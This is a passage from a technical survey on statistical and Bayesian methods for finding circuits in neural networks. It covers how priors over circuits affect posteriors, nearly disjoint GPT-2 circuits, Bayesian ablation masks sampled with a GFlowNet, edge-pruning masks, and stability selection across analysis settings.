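As in the six-component toy network, these tests do not change the prior odds between the circuits that pass them. With a uniform prior over the 85 perfect circuits, each has a posterior of about 1.2%, and more results of the same kind would not affect this.

The researcher also has to decide whether the prior is uniform over circuits or over gate readings. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues searched circuits of every size and found 59, with 114,230 gate readings in total. The circuit with 24 readings, which comes from this network, has a prior probability of 1.7% if the prior is uniform over circuits, but 0.02% if it is uniform over readings. The test results don't change this eightyfold difference, because every reading passed every test.

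A prior that favours small circuits would break some of the ties, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, sparsity did not identify a single best explanation. No one could check whether a posterior over these lists was calibrated either, because the networks learned their own solutions and the correct circuits are not known.

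Even a flat posterior can be informative. If every surviving circuit includes a particular neuron, that neuron's posterior inclusion probability is 1, however uncertain the rest of the circuit is.

### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Researchers cannot enumerate every circuit in a language model, but they can still search for more than one that performs the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, look for circuits in GPT-2 that work with every other edge set to zero, then search again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. On the name-completion task they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both favour the right name every time. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. They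 found similar pairs on eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues then ran the name-completion search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Those 11 edges alone get over 90% of the sentences right, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all. The circuits therefore differ a great deal but share a core, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against one.

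Within those 11 edges they found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy, which runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head, then to the output. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduces it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from their search, they found no circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%. They did find good circuits without these edges when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, and they conclude that no single edge is indispensable.

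The three-edge circuit may not work the way the full model does. Its attention head is one of those Wang and colleagues found to make the right name less likely. Nothing in the circuit directs the head's attention, so it may suppress each name in proportion to how often it occurs. The giver's name appears twice, so it would be suppressed more. Chen and colleagues don't test this, and their accuracy score could not show the difference because it records only whether the right name scores higher than the wrong one.

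More demanding data narrow the range of candidate circuits. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two name-completion circuits was 6.4% when the search targeted only the right answer, and 34.0% when it had to match the model's whole distribution over next tokens.

### What the existence theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that such pairs should be common. They assume each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. A large network has very many possible circuits. If their sums fall into a limited number of distinguishable values, many circuits must have nearly the same sum, and some of these will share few edges. If both circuits' scores also differ from the full model's by less than half its winning margin, both give the model's answers. The limit is half the margin because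 the top score can fall while the runner-up rises.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Two circuits with nearly equal sums agree with each other, but they could both disagree with the full model, so the proof has to assume that they stay close to it. The counting step also needs more circuits than distinguishable results. The proof bounds the number of results by

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where s is the number of edges in a circuit, B is the largest effect of any edge on any score, δ is a negligible difference, and D is the number of output scores recorded over all prompts. K grows exponentially with the number of prompts, while the number of circuits is fixed. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per head and MLP, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With two scores per prompt and only two distinguishable values for each score, K reaches 2¹⁵⁶ after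 78 prompts, and the guarantee lapses. The argument explains why a small test set leaves many circuits standing. The case that the ambiguity persists in larger test sets depends on the experiments.

### Different edges, same mechanism

Two circuits that share few edges may still each capture part of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence for this in their study of how models copy rare and common tokens. Their paper shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper but doesn't respond to it directly. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, repeating each extraction three times with fresh data.

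In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions for the same frequency band. Yet across the five models, circuits from one extraction reached 99.0% to 101.7% of the original accuracy on the test data of another. How much the circuits share also depends on how strictly one defines sharing. In the largest model, the edges common to all five sets of inputs recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, but edges common to at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Chen and colleagues use an even stricter criterion, counting only edges found in all 20 runs, which probably understates what their circuits have in common.

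To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.21. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore recognise separate mechanisms, at least in tiny models built to have them.

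The interchange interventions are weaker evidence. Swapping activations between rare-token and common-token prompts gave the predicted answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, about as often as swaps within a band. But the swaps were late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. The model has probably computed the answer by then, so the result shows that it stores the answer in the same form for both kinds of token, though it could have computed the answer differently for each.

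Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three reasons for the variation between circuits. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may do the same job, or the network may contain independent pathways. Their results support the first two but do not settle the third. Independent pathways that are each sufficient belong on the list of hypotheses as a single entry, "either suffices", rather than as rivals. They suggest Bayesian circuit discovery as future work.

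### Grouping before assigning priors

If several circuits are versions of one mechanism, a uniform prior over circuits favours whichever mechanism has the most versions. The remedy is to put equivalent circuits into groups, assign a prior p(g) to each group g, and divide it among the members. When all members of a group give the data the same probability,

p(g | D) ∝ p(D | g) p(g)

and the number of members no longer matters.

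Suppose nine circuits are versions of mechanism X, one circuit represents mechanism Y, and a test result is three times as likely under Y as under X (all figures invented). With a uniform prior over circuits, the prior odds for X are 9 to 1, and its posterior probability after the test is 0.75. If the two mechanisms have equal priors instead, the same result gives X a posterior of 0.25, making Y the more probable mechanism.

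Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on the 59-circuit network, and four of them fitted, in a total of 12 placements. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none", are the same formula with the 0s and 1s of the intermediate values relabelled, and they occupy the same neurons. The other two, which contain a redundant extra step, form a second such pair. Merging the pairs leaves two algorithms, a short one with two placements and a long one with four. A uniform prior over placements gives the short algorithm a probability of only 1/3, because the long one fits in more places. A uniform prior over algorithms gives it 1/2.

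A researcher also has to decide which readings count as equivalent. The NAND and NOR readings are equivalent if the only tests are ordinary inputs, but not if interchange interventions are allowed. Grouping them would hide a difference that an experiment could detect.

Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate equivalence by comparing the internal representations of many networks that implement each interpretation. In one test, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 transformers for each algorithm. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different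 sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

A uniform prior over the six algorithms gives the sorting family a probability of 2/3, while a uniform prior over the two families gives it 1/2. The sorting algorithms have a similarity of 0.43, which makes them neither identical nor unrelated, so a compromise between the two priors seems reasonable. Sun and Toneva compare different networks, so their method would need to be adapted to group circuits within a single network.

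### Questions on which the survivors agree

The choice of prior has no effect on some predictions. If every surviving hypothesis gives an outcome the same probability, the weighted average is that probability, whatever the weights. All 85 perfect circuits in the first XOR network produce the same outputs for the four possible inputs, so averaging over them predicts those outputs under any prior. The circuits may predict different effects of removing a particular neuron, in which case the prior affects the average.

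In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turn this into a stopping rule. Their procedure starts with every candidate model that fits the observations and performs an intervention on which at least two disagree. It discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result and repeats until no permitted intervention separates those that remain. If the original list included the true model, all the remaining candidates agree with it about every permitted intervention, so the researcher doesn't need to know which one is true. The procedure uses no priors and requires exact agreement, with a small tolerance for continuous measurements.

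Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers. Each image contains three coloured digits. One digit determines which of the other two the network should classify as large or small. In the observed images, colour correlates with size, so high accuracy doesn't reveal whether a network uses shapes or colours. The permitted interventions recoloured digits or swapped them for others, up to a fixed overall limit. The procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image on average. In all 1,728 runs with the true model on the list, the remaining models' predictions stayed within the tolerance of 0.05 for every permitted intervention.

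The guarantee fails without warning if the true model is not among the candidates. Three of the networks had a hidden route around an internal unit that was essential in every candidate. When the researchers could also set that unit directly, 97% of the runs with the largest cost limit ended in a false certificate. The procedure never tested the unit because the candidates did not differ on it. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates.

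According to Khanzadeh and colleagues, it takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks to detect, with probability 1 − β, a certificate that is wrong on a fraction ρ of interventions. For example, if a certificate is wrong on 5% of interventions, about 60 checks give a 95% chance of detecting it.

### Choosing the next intervention

Any intervention on which the survivors disagree will teach the researcher something, but some teach more than others. A standard measure is the expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no result with probability p, the uncertainty is

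H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If hypothesis h gives survival under intervention a the probability p_h(a), the expected gain is

EIG(a) = H(Σ p(h) p_h(a)) − Σ p(h) H(p_h(a))

The first term is the uncertainty about the result before the test. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the researcher knew the right hypothesis.

In the two-head example with equal priors and a 10% error rate, the averaged probability that the behaviour survives ablating A is 0.63, so the outcome has an uncertainty of 0.95 bits. Noise accounts for 0.47 bits of this, leaving an expected information gain of 0.48 bits. Ablating both heads has an expected gain of zero. The table also shows the values when a fourth hypothesis, that neither head matters, is included.

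| Intervention | Three hypotheses | Four hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0.48 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Ablate B | 0.48 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Ablate both | 0 bits | 0.41 bits |

Like the certificates, expected information gain doesn't account for the possibility that the list of candidates is incomplete, so a test's score doesn't include the value of discovering this. A researcher who uses it to choose tests should reserve some for interventions that seem worthless by this measure.

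The expected information gain also depends on the likelihood. With three hypotheses, ablating A would yield 0.92 bits if there were no errors and 0.11 bits with an error rate of 30%. After the behaviour has persisted through one ablation of A, ablating B yields 0.53 bits. Ablating A again on another prompt yields 0.12 bits if errors are independent, and nothing if they always affect every prompt in the same way.

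Sixteen error-free yes-or-no tests could reduce 45,543 explanations to one if each test halved the remaining candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee this with fewer tests. But such tests may not exist if some explanations are indistinguishable.

When the expected gain is zero for every permitted intervention, all hypotheses with nonzero posterior probability predict the same results for those interventions. This is the same condition as Khanzadeh and colleagues' stopping rule, but they warn that checking it requires the complete list of hypotheses. A posterior estimated from a sample could show no disagreement only because the sample missed the few hypotheses that disagree.

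## A posterior over ablation masks in a 24-unit layer

In the small logic networks, each circuit either passed or failed the tests, with no ranking among those that passed. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2026) also tried every combination of parts, but they scored each one by how well the network still performed and turned the scores into a probability distribution. They derive this distribution from Bayes' rule and call it a posterior, but it mostly describes which ablations the network tolerates, not how certain anyone is about the mechanism.

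### The network and its masks

The network is the Integrated Semantics and Control model, a small model of how people retrieve different facts about the same thing in different contexts. It takes one of 350 animals and one of 36 tasks as input, and outputs yes-or-no predictions for 2,896 features. Each task is a class of features, such as an animal's behaviour, its internal parts or the places where it lives. Given "elephant" and the category task, the network should switch on "is an animal" and keep features from other tasks off, even if they are true of elephants.

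A layer of 24 units represents the task, and each unit has an activation between 0 and 1. Nam and colleagues ablate units in this layer by setting their activations to zero. A mask is a string of 24 digits, with 1 for each unit kept and 0 for each unit ablated, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, masks. Running the network with every mask on all 36 tasks takes nearly 100 GPU-hours.

Zero is a less arbitrary replacement value for ablated units here than in GPT-2, because training included a "null task" in which all 24 units were set to zero and the correct answer for every feature was no. Ablating the whole layer therefore recreates a state that occurred in training, but ablating only some of the units may not.

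Testing every combination matters because single ablations can be misleading. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that plays Space Invaders. Removing one neuron with all its connections barely changed the score, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single ablation. When they averaged each neuron's contribution over many combinations of ablations, this neuron was the most important. In a few pairs, ablating a second part restored performance that the first ablation had disrupted.

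### From accuracy to odds

Most features are false for most animals, so a network could get most answers right by always answering no. Nam and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on a task as

p = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of true features that the network predicts, and specificity is the share of false features that it rejects. A network that always answers no has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so p is 0.

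If p is treated as the probability of a correct answer, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives mask m the probability

P(m | task, correct) = p(m) / Σ p(m′)

This formula gives the probability that someone picked a particular mask, given that they chose it at random, asked the masked network one question and reported only that the answer was correct. One correct answer is weak evidence, so the posterior is nearly flat. A mask with an accuracy of 0.95 is only 1.9 times as probable as one with an accuracy of 0.50. To sharpen the contrast, Nam and colleagues replaced p with the odds, p/(1 − p). The odds are 19 for the first mask and 1 for the second, so the first becomes 19 times as probable.

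They also considered treating every prediction as a separate trial. With 350 animals and 2,896 features there are 1,013,600 predictions, so this likelihood would put almost all the probability on a few near-perfect masks. Even after only 1,000 independent correct answers in a row, a mask with an accuracy of 0.95 would be about 39,000 times as probable as one with 0.94.

Nam and colleagues rejected this option because it erases the subtler differences in performance between masks. Their objection makes sense because they want to describe the whole range of masks that work. But if the question is which mask someone used, a posterior should concentrate as the correct answers accumulate, though more slowly than this because the predictions are not independent.

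### Whether the odds still give a posterior

The odds-based weights fail McAlinn and Takanashi's test for loss-based updating because their total over all possible results depends on the mask. For a mask with accuracy p, plain accuracy gives a correct answer weight p and an incorrect one 1 − p, so the total is always 1. The odds-based weights are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, which add up to 2 for a mask with an accuracy of 0.50 and to about 19.05 for a mask with 0.95.

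The test can be avoided because Nam and colleagues condition only on correct answers. Dividing all the odds by the largest gives numbers between 0 and 1 that could serve as likelihoods, but they would no longer be the measured accuracies. Alternatively, one can keep plain accuracy as the likelihood and use a prior proportional to 1/(1 − p), which makes the mask with an accuracy of 0.95 ten times as probable at the start as the one with 0.50. This prior is far from uniform, and it depends on the ablation results before the likelihood is applied.

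The odds have a meaning as a frequency that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Suppose someone runs each mask until the network makes its first mistake, and collects all the correct answers. A mask with accuracy p contributes p/(1 − p) correct answers on average, so its probability is its expected share of the collection.

Nam and colleagues justify using odds instead of plain accuracy by their agreement with other measures. They compare the mask distributions of two tasks by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of units one would have to flip to turn one distribution into the other. This distance correlates with the cosine similarity of the tasks' ordinary activations at 0.89 when computed with odds, compared with 0.66 for plain accuracy. This is a weak argument, because ablation is meant to find what the activations don't show.

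The order in which the network learned the tasks is a better check. It correlates at 0.71 to 0.75 with the entropy of the odds-based distributions, compared with 0.57 for the total activation of the task units. Distributions based on plain accuracy do not track it. Checks like this are reasonable for choosing a summary statistic, but they do not supply a likelihood, which has to come from a model of how the data arise.

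Another problem is that the odds grow without bound as p approaches 1. Raising the accuracy from 0.50 to 0.91 multiplies them by about ten, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.999. A perfect mask would have infinite odds and receive all the probability. To prevent this, Nam and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind both sensitivity and specificity. The resulting estimates are the posterior means of the two rates under a uniform prior. The amount of data affects the calculation only through this adjustment.

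The correction makes the largest possible odds depend on the size of the task. With 100 true and 10,000 false features (invented counts), a perfect mask has odds of about 200. With 1,000 true features, the odds are about 1,800. Perfect masks can therefore dominate the distribution more in one task than in another simply because the first has more true features.

### A uniform prior over masks

Under a uniform prior over masks, the expected number of units kept is 12 of the 24, or half, as with the heads of GPT-2 small. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, give the standard deviation as √m/2 for m variables, or about 2.4 units in this layer. Only 12,951 masks, or 0.08% of the total, keep 20 units or more. Even if each of these had 100 times the weight of each remaining mask (an invented figure), their combined probability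 would be only about 7%.

*On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) describes how a uniform prior over subsets can outweigh the data. In a study of 4,088 genes, this prior left most posterior inclusion probabilities near 0.5, as if half the genes might matter. An alternative prior gives every subset size the same total probability and divides it equally among the subsets of that size. With it, one gene had an inclusion probability of 0.97, and 97% of the genes were below 0.005.

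The alternative also has a weakness, because it gives the full set as much prior probability as the empty one. In a study of infant obesity with 47 variables, it made the model with all 47 the most probable. Berger and colleagues therefore compare priors that favour smaller sets. Some of these priors, applied to the 24 task units, give the following results.

| Prior | Expected units kept | Probability of keeping all 24 | Probability of keeping none |
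|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over masks | 12 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| Uniform over sizes | 12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Falls in a straight line with size | 8 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Proportional to 1/(1 + size) | 5.6 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

A uniform prior counts each mask once, which is a natural choice for surveying which ablations the network tolerates. But if the prior is meant to express a belief about which units belong to a circuit, it puts most of its probability on circuits that contain about half of the units.

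The choice of prior also affects Nam and colleagues' measure of a unit's importance, 1 − H, where H is the entropy in bits of whether the unit is kept. A unit kept in half the masks has an importance of 0, and a unit that is always kept or always ablated has an importance of 1. Every unit has an importance of 0 before anyone runs an ablation only because the uniform prior keeps each unit half the time. Under the prior that expects eight units, each would start with an importance of 0.08.

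### Dependence between units

Importance correlated with activation at 0.66, but many highly active units had low importance. Someone who looked only at the activations would have assumed that those units mattered. The importance measure doesn't separate helpful units from harmful ones, because a unit that must be ablated scores as high as one that must be kept.

Importance can also miss units that matter only in combination. If the 16 working masks of the six-component XOR network are equally probable and the rest have probability zero, all six components have zero importance, including the five whose ablation breaks the output.

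The joint distribution does reveal the dependence. Nam and colleagues measure it as

ΔH = 1 − H(mask) / Σ H(unit)

where H(mask) is the entropy of the whole distribution and the sum runs over the separate entropies of the units. In the XOR network the separate entropies add up to 6 bits and the joint entropy is 4 bits, so ΔH is 33%. In the semantic network the average was 4.62%, and Nam and colleagues conclude that its task representations are predominantly modular, with little reliance on interactions.

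ΔH can still be small when units interact strongly, because irrelevant units add to both entropies. A hypothetical layer might have four pairs of units in which either member of a pair suffices, and 16 units that do nothing. If all working masks are equally probable, its ΔH is 4.3%, close to the measured value, even though a third of its units have a backup.

A mask drawn from one of the 36 distributions also gives information about which task it came from. Seeing the whole mask removes 82.6% of the uncertainty about the task on average, while knowing only that one particular unit was kept usually removes about 4.2%. If the tasks are equally likely, the whole mask narrows 36 tasks down to the equivalent of about two.

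Nam and colleagues conclude that groups of units encode the tasks and that each unit takes part in several. Weak, partly redundant evidence from separate units could account for the 82.6%, because twenty-four contributions of 4.2% would add up to 101% if they did not overlap. This explanation would also fit the low value of ΔH. The gap between 4.2% and 82.6% is therefore not itself evidence that units interact.

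### Sampling masks with a GFlowNet

Doubling the layer to 48 units would multiply the number of masks by 16.8 million, so the exhaustive method is impractical for larger layers. Nam and colleagues therefore trained a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to sample masks. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. In this case, it starts with the mask that keeps every unit, and at each step it either ablates one more unit or stops. The reward is the odds of the finished mask. The GFlowNet took about 1% of the computing time of the exact calculation.

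Because they had the exact distribution for this network, they could check the sampler against it. They drew 100,000 masks from the sampler and 100,000 from the exact distribution, then compared both samples with the exact distribution in three ways. The results were almost indistinguishable by eye, but the sampler's average usually fell outside the 95% confidence interval for exact sampling. It fell inside for 10 of the 36 tasks (27.8%) on the Pearson correlation, 6 (16.7%) on the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 3 (8.3%) on the Wasserstein distance. An exact sampler should fall inside for most tasks, so the sampler's errors, though small, are too consistent to be chance.

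Training a GFlowNet reduces the mismatch between the probability flowing forward through each step and the flow computed backward from the rewards. With no mismatch, the GFlowNet samples correctly. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error when some mismatch remains. The bound shrinks with the square root of the training loss, so a loss 100 times smaller makes it only ten times tighter. It also depends on how well the training examples cover the steps where the two flows disagree, and becomes infinite if training leaves out any of those steps.

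Nam and colleagues trained on steps from a memory that held the first 167,772 masks the sampler visited, or 1% of all masks. The sampler therefore had to generalise to much of the space without any guarantee from the theorem. This may explain the misses, but Nam and colleagues did not test it. In a larger layer, no one could compute the exact distribution to measure the errors.

### Tolerance and belief

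Suppose a task needs one unit and the other 23 do nothing. After the exhaustive search, a researcher should be certain that this unit alone is the smallest sufficient circuit. But the mask distribution would still be spread over the 8.4 million masks that keep the unit. Testing more animals would make the estimate of each mask's accuracy more precise but leave the distribution about as broad. High entropy in the mask distribution is therefore a sign of many irrelevant units, whereas in a posterior over mechanisms it is a sign of too little evidence.

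Calibration has no obvious meaning here either. Many masks work at the same time, so a probability of 0.001 for a mask can't turn out true or false.

Tolerance to ablation is also a poor guide to what a part does in the intact network. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the main name-writing heads while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, and the margin of the right name fell sharply. If the backups could respond, many masks without the main heads would still score well, even though those heads produce much of the margin when nothing is ablated.

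Masks in a language model would raise a further problem, because ablation there is a matter of degree. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that carry a model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They varied the signal from its normal value (a dose of +1) through zero to its opposite (−1). Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution to the answer roughly in proportion to the dose. Replacing a neuron's activation with zero or its average gave a different dose on each prompt, so a mask's accuracy across prompts would mix the effects of weakening a signal with those of reversing it.

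An ordinary posterior would be useful when a researcher can test only some of the masks. It would describe the researcher's uncertainty about the accuracies of the untested masks. That uncertainty would shrink with each test and disappear once all the masks had been tested. Nam and colleagues don't attempt to compute such a posterior, nor do they average predictions over masks.

*GFlowOut* (2022) uses a GFlowNet to learn a distribution over dropout masks, which switch off some of a network's units, and averages the network's predictions over several sampled masks. The average better reflects uncertainty in the network's own task, such as labelling an image, but isn't a prediction of what an ablation would do.

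### Masks learned by gradient descent

Other methods assign numbers between 0 and 1 to the parts of a network to find a single circuit. Gradient descent cannot choose a circuit's edges directly, because it works by small adjustments and an edge is either in the circuit or out of it. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each edge a random mask value. A value of 1 keeps the edge's normal signal, 0 replaces it with the signal from an altered prompt, and any value in between mixes the two.

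The method draws each value by passing a random number through an S-shaped function with an adjustable shift, stretching the result to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and clipping it to between 0 and 1. Clipping makes exact zeros and ones possible, while the shift can still change gradually. Training adjusts the shifts to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's and to push the number of edges towards a target. A threshold, such as 0.5, then turns the values into one circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues used the method on CodeLlama-13B and found circuits that contain about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges and match its performance on a logic task.

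The method uses randomness to help training, and its final values are a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose the circuit needs only one of two edges. If the method kept each edge independently with probability 0.5, the circuit would fail a quarter of the time because both would be missing. Because training also favors using few edges, it tends to keep one edge with certainty and drop the other. The final values then don't show that the choice was arbitrary.

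Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use the words "prior" and "posterior" for the circuit itself. They replace each attention head's activation h with

λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's normal activations, and λ is a trainable number between 0 and 1. The training loss has two parts. One is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the noisy one, and the other is the KL divergence of the "posterior" from the "prior".

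In their derivation, the prior is the distribution of the noise and the posterior is the distribution of the noisy activation. Both are distributions over the values a head can take, not over circuits. The divergence between them measures how much of the head's signal gets through. Averaged over inputs, it is −ln(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ), which is 0 when λ is 0, 0.44 when λ is 0.5 and 2.21 when λ is 0.9. A λ of 0.9 means that the activation is a mixture of 90% signal and 10% noise, not that the head has a 90% chance of belonging to the circuit.

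After training, Bian and colleagues keep a chosen number of heads with the highest λ. On the name-completion task, this matched the published circuit better than the rival methods did, but on a task of completing a range of years, an older greedy search did better. λ also depends on how heavily the loss weights the second divergence. Increasing that weight lowered the average λ for the same network and task.

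## How often an edge survives across analysis choices

Every circuit search has settings that the researcher must choose, such as how much influence an edge needs to stay in the circuit. Computing an edge's survival rate across many settings, or across many samples of the data, takes far less computation than computing a posterior inclusion probability. But the survival rate measures how consistently a method selects the edge, and a method can make the same mistake across settings and samples.

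### One graph, many thresholds

Parekh's *CIRCUS* (March 2026) starts from an attribution graph, which maps how strongly a model's learned features influence one another and the output. The full graph is too dense to read, so researchers prune the weaker parts. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under B different settings and gives each edge e the score

s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the strict consensus circuit. Parekh sorts the other edges into contingent ones, which depend on the settings, and noise.

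The consensus is trivial if the settings are nested, meaning that each stricter setting keeps a subset of the edges that the looser ones keep. Suppose ten settings differ only in their threshold on one fixed influence score, which runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. An edge with an influence of 0.35 passes three of the ten thresholds, so its s(e) is 0.3, which is just its influence rounded down to the nearest tenth. The consensus is whatever the strictest threshold keeps. A consensus is only informative if the settings rank the edges differently.

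Parekh tested CIRCUS on Gemma-2-2B with 50 prompts and on Llama-3.2-1B with 20. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned circuits, yet explained a comparable amount of the influence in the graph. That comparison relies on the same graph that produced the circuits. Activation patching is a more independent test because it swaps activations between runs of the model. Consensus nodes had a recovery score of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for non-consensus nodes with similar influence. The influence-matched nodes did worse than random ones, which is odd because they should have done better if influence were a good guide to causal effect.

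The consensus as a whole therefore seems to contain parts that matter. The stability score is much less useful for judging individual parts. Its correlation with the effect of ablation was only 0.29, so a linear fit explains about 8% of the variation.

### Why s(e) is not a posterior

Parekh compares s(e) to Bayesian inclusion probabilities as an analogy and acknowledges that it is not a formal posterior. Suppose eight of ten settings return circuit 1, which contains edge e, and the other two return circuit 2, which doesn't. Then s(e) is 0.8, but the calculation uses no ablation results. In Bayesian terms, 0.8 is a prior probability for someone who plans to pick one of the ten settings at random and accept the circuit it returns.

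Computing a posterior would require a likelihood. If the results of some ablations were nine times as probable under circuit 2 as under circuit 1, the posterior inclusion probability of e would be 8/(8 + 2 × 9), or about 0.31.

If the analyst added ten stricter settings to the hand-picked grid and all of them dropped e, s(e) would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the analyst would have learned nothing about the network. If the graph contains a strong but spurious influence, its edge can survive every setting and score 1.

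There is good evidence that a stable circuit can be uninformative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of them. With one common search method, these recurring components made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. Yet ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. On a Boolean logic task, the recurring components mattered little more than an equal number of random components of the same type.

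When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, the recurring neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit, but ablating them hurt performance on their own task far more than on other tasks. Li and Subramani also compared two search methods, and the choice of method apparently affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

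A frequency score is still worth having. CIRCUS needs only one attribution graph, and pruning it again takes almost no compute, whereas a posterior would require a likelihood and a new round of interventions. A low score is probably more useful than a high one, because a researcher shouldn't base an explanation on an edge that survives only one choice of threshold, whatever the correct prior is.

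### Stability selection

Statisticians have used the same idea for regressions with too many variables. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) draw random halves of the data, run a selection method on each half, and record how often it chooses each variable. They repeat this for a range of penalties on model size and keep the variables whose selection frequency reaches a threshold at one or more of the penalties.

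Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate stability selection with 115 measurements of vitamin production in a bacterium and the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so that any shuffled gene a method chose would be a mistake. The lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, included 14 shuffled genes when cross-validation chose its penalty. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled. A version that also randomised the lasso's penalties ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one.

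Unlike CIRCUS, stability selection can come with a guarantee about mistakes. If V is the number of irrelevant variables selected, its expected value satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

where p is the number of candidate variables and q is the average number that the method selects from half the data across the whole range of penalties. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in a standard version of its graph. If a search kept 200 of them on average and π were 0.9 (both invented), the bound would be about 1.5 false edges.

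The bound requires the method to do at least as well as random guessing, and the irrelevant variables to be exchangeable, which roughly means that the method is equally likely to select any of them by mistake. Circuit searches probably violate the second condition. Li and Subramani found that MLPs were about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit, so an irrelevant MLP may well be more likely to be selected than an irrelevant attention head. The bound also assumes that the data are resampled, so it doesn't apply to CIRCUS, which changes only the settings.

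Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove both assumptions by changing what counts as an error. They bound the expected number of selected variables that the original method would rarely choose. By this definition, an irrelevant variable is not an error if some systematic bias makes the method choose it often.

### Resampling prompts and changing methods

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data or the method changes. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on completing names, completing a range of years, and matching verbs to their subjects. Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes too many runs for most models, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

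Part of the instability comes from the network. In exact measurements on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A search averages these noisy scores and applies a cut-off, so small changes in the scores can add or remove edges.

Méloux and colleagues ran the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original dataset. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.561 for the bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

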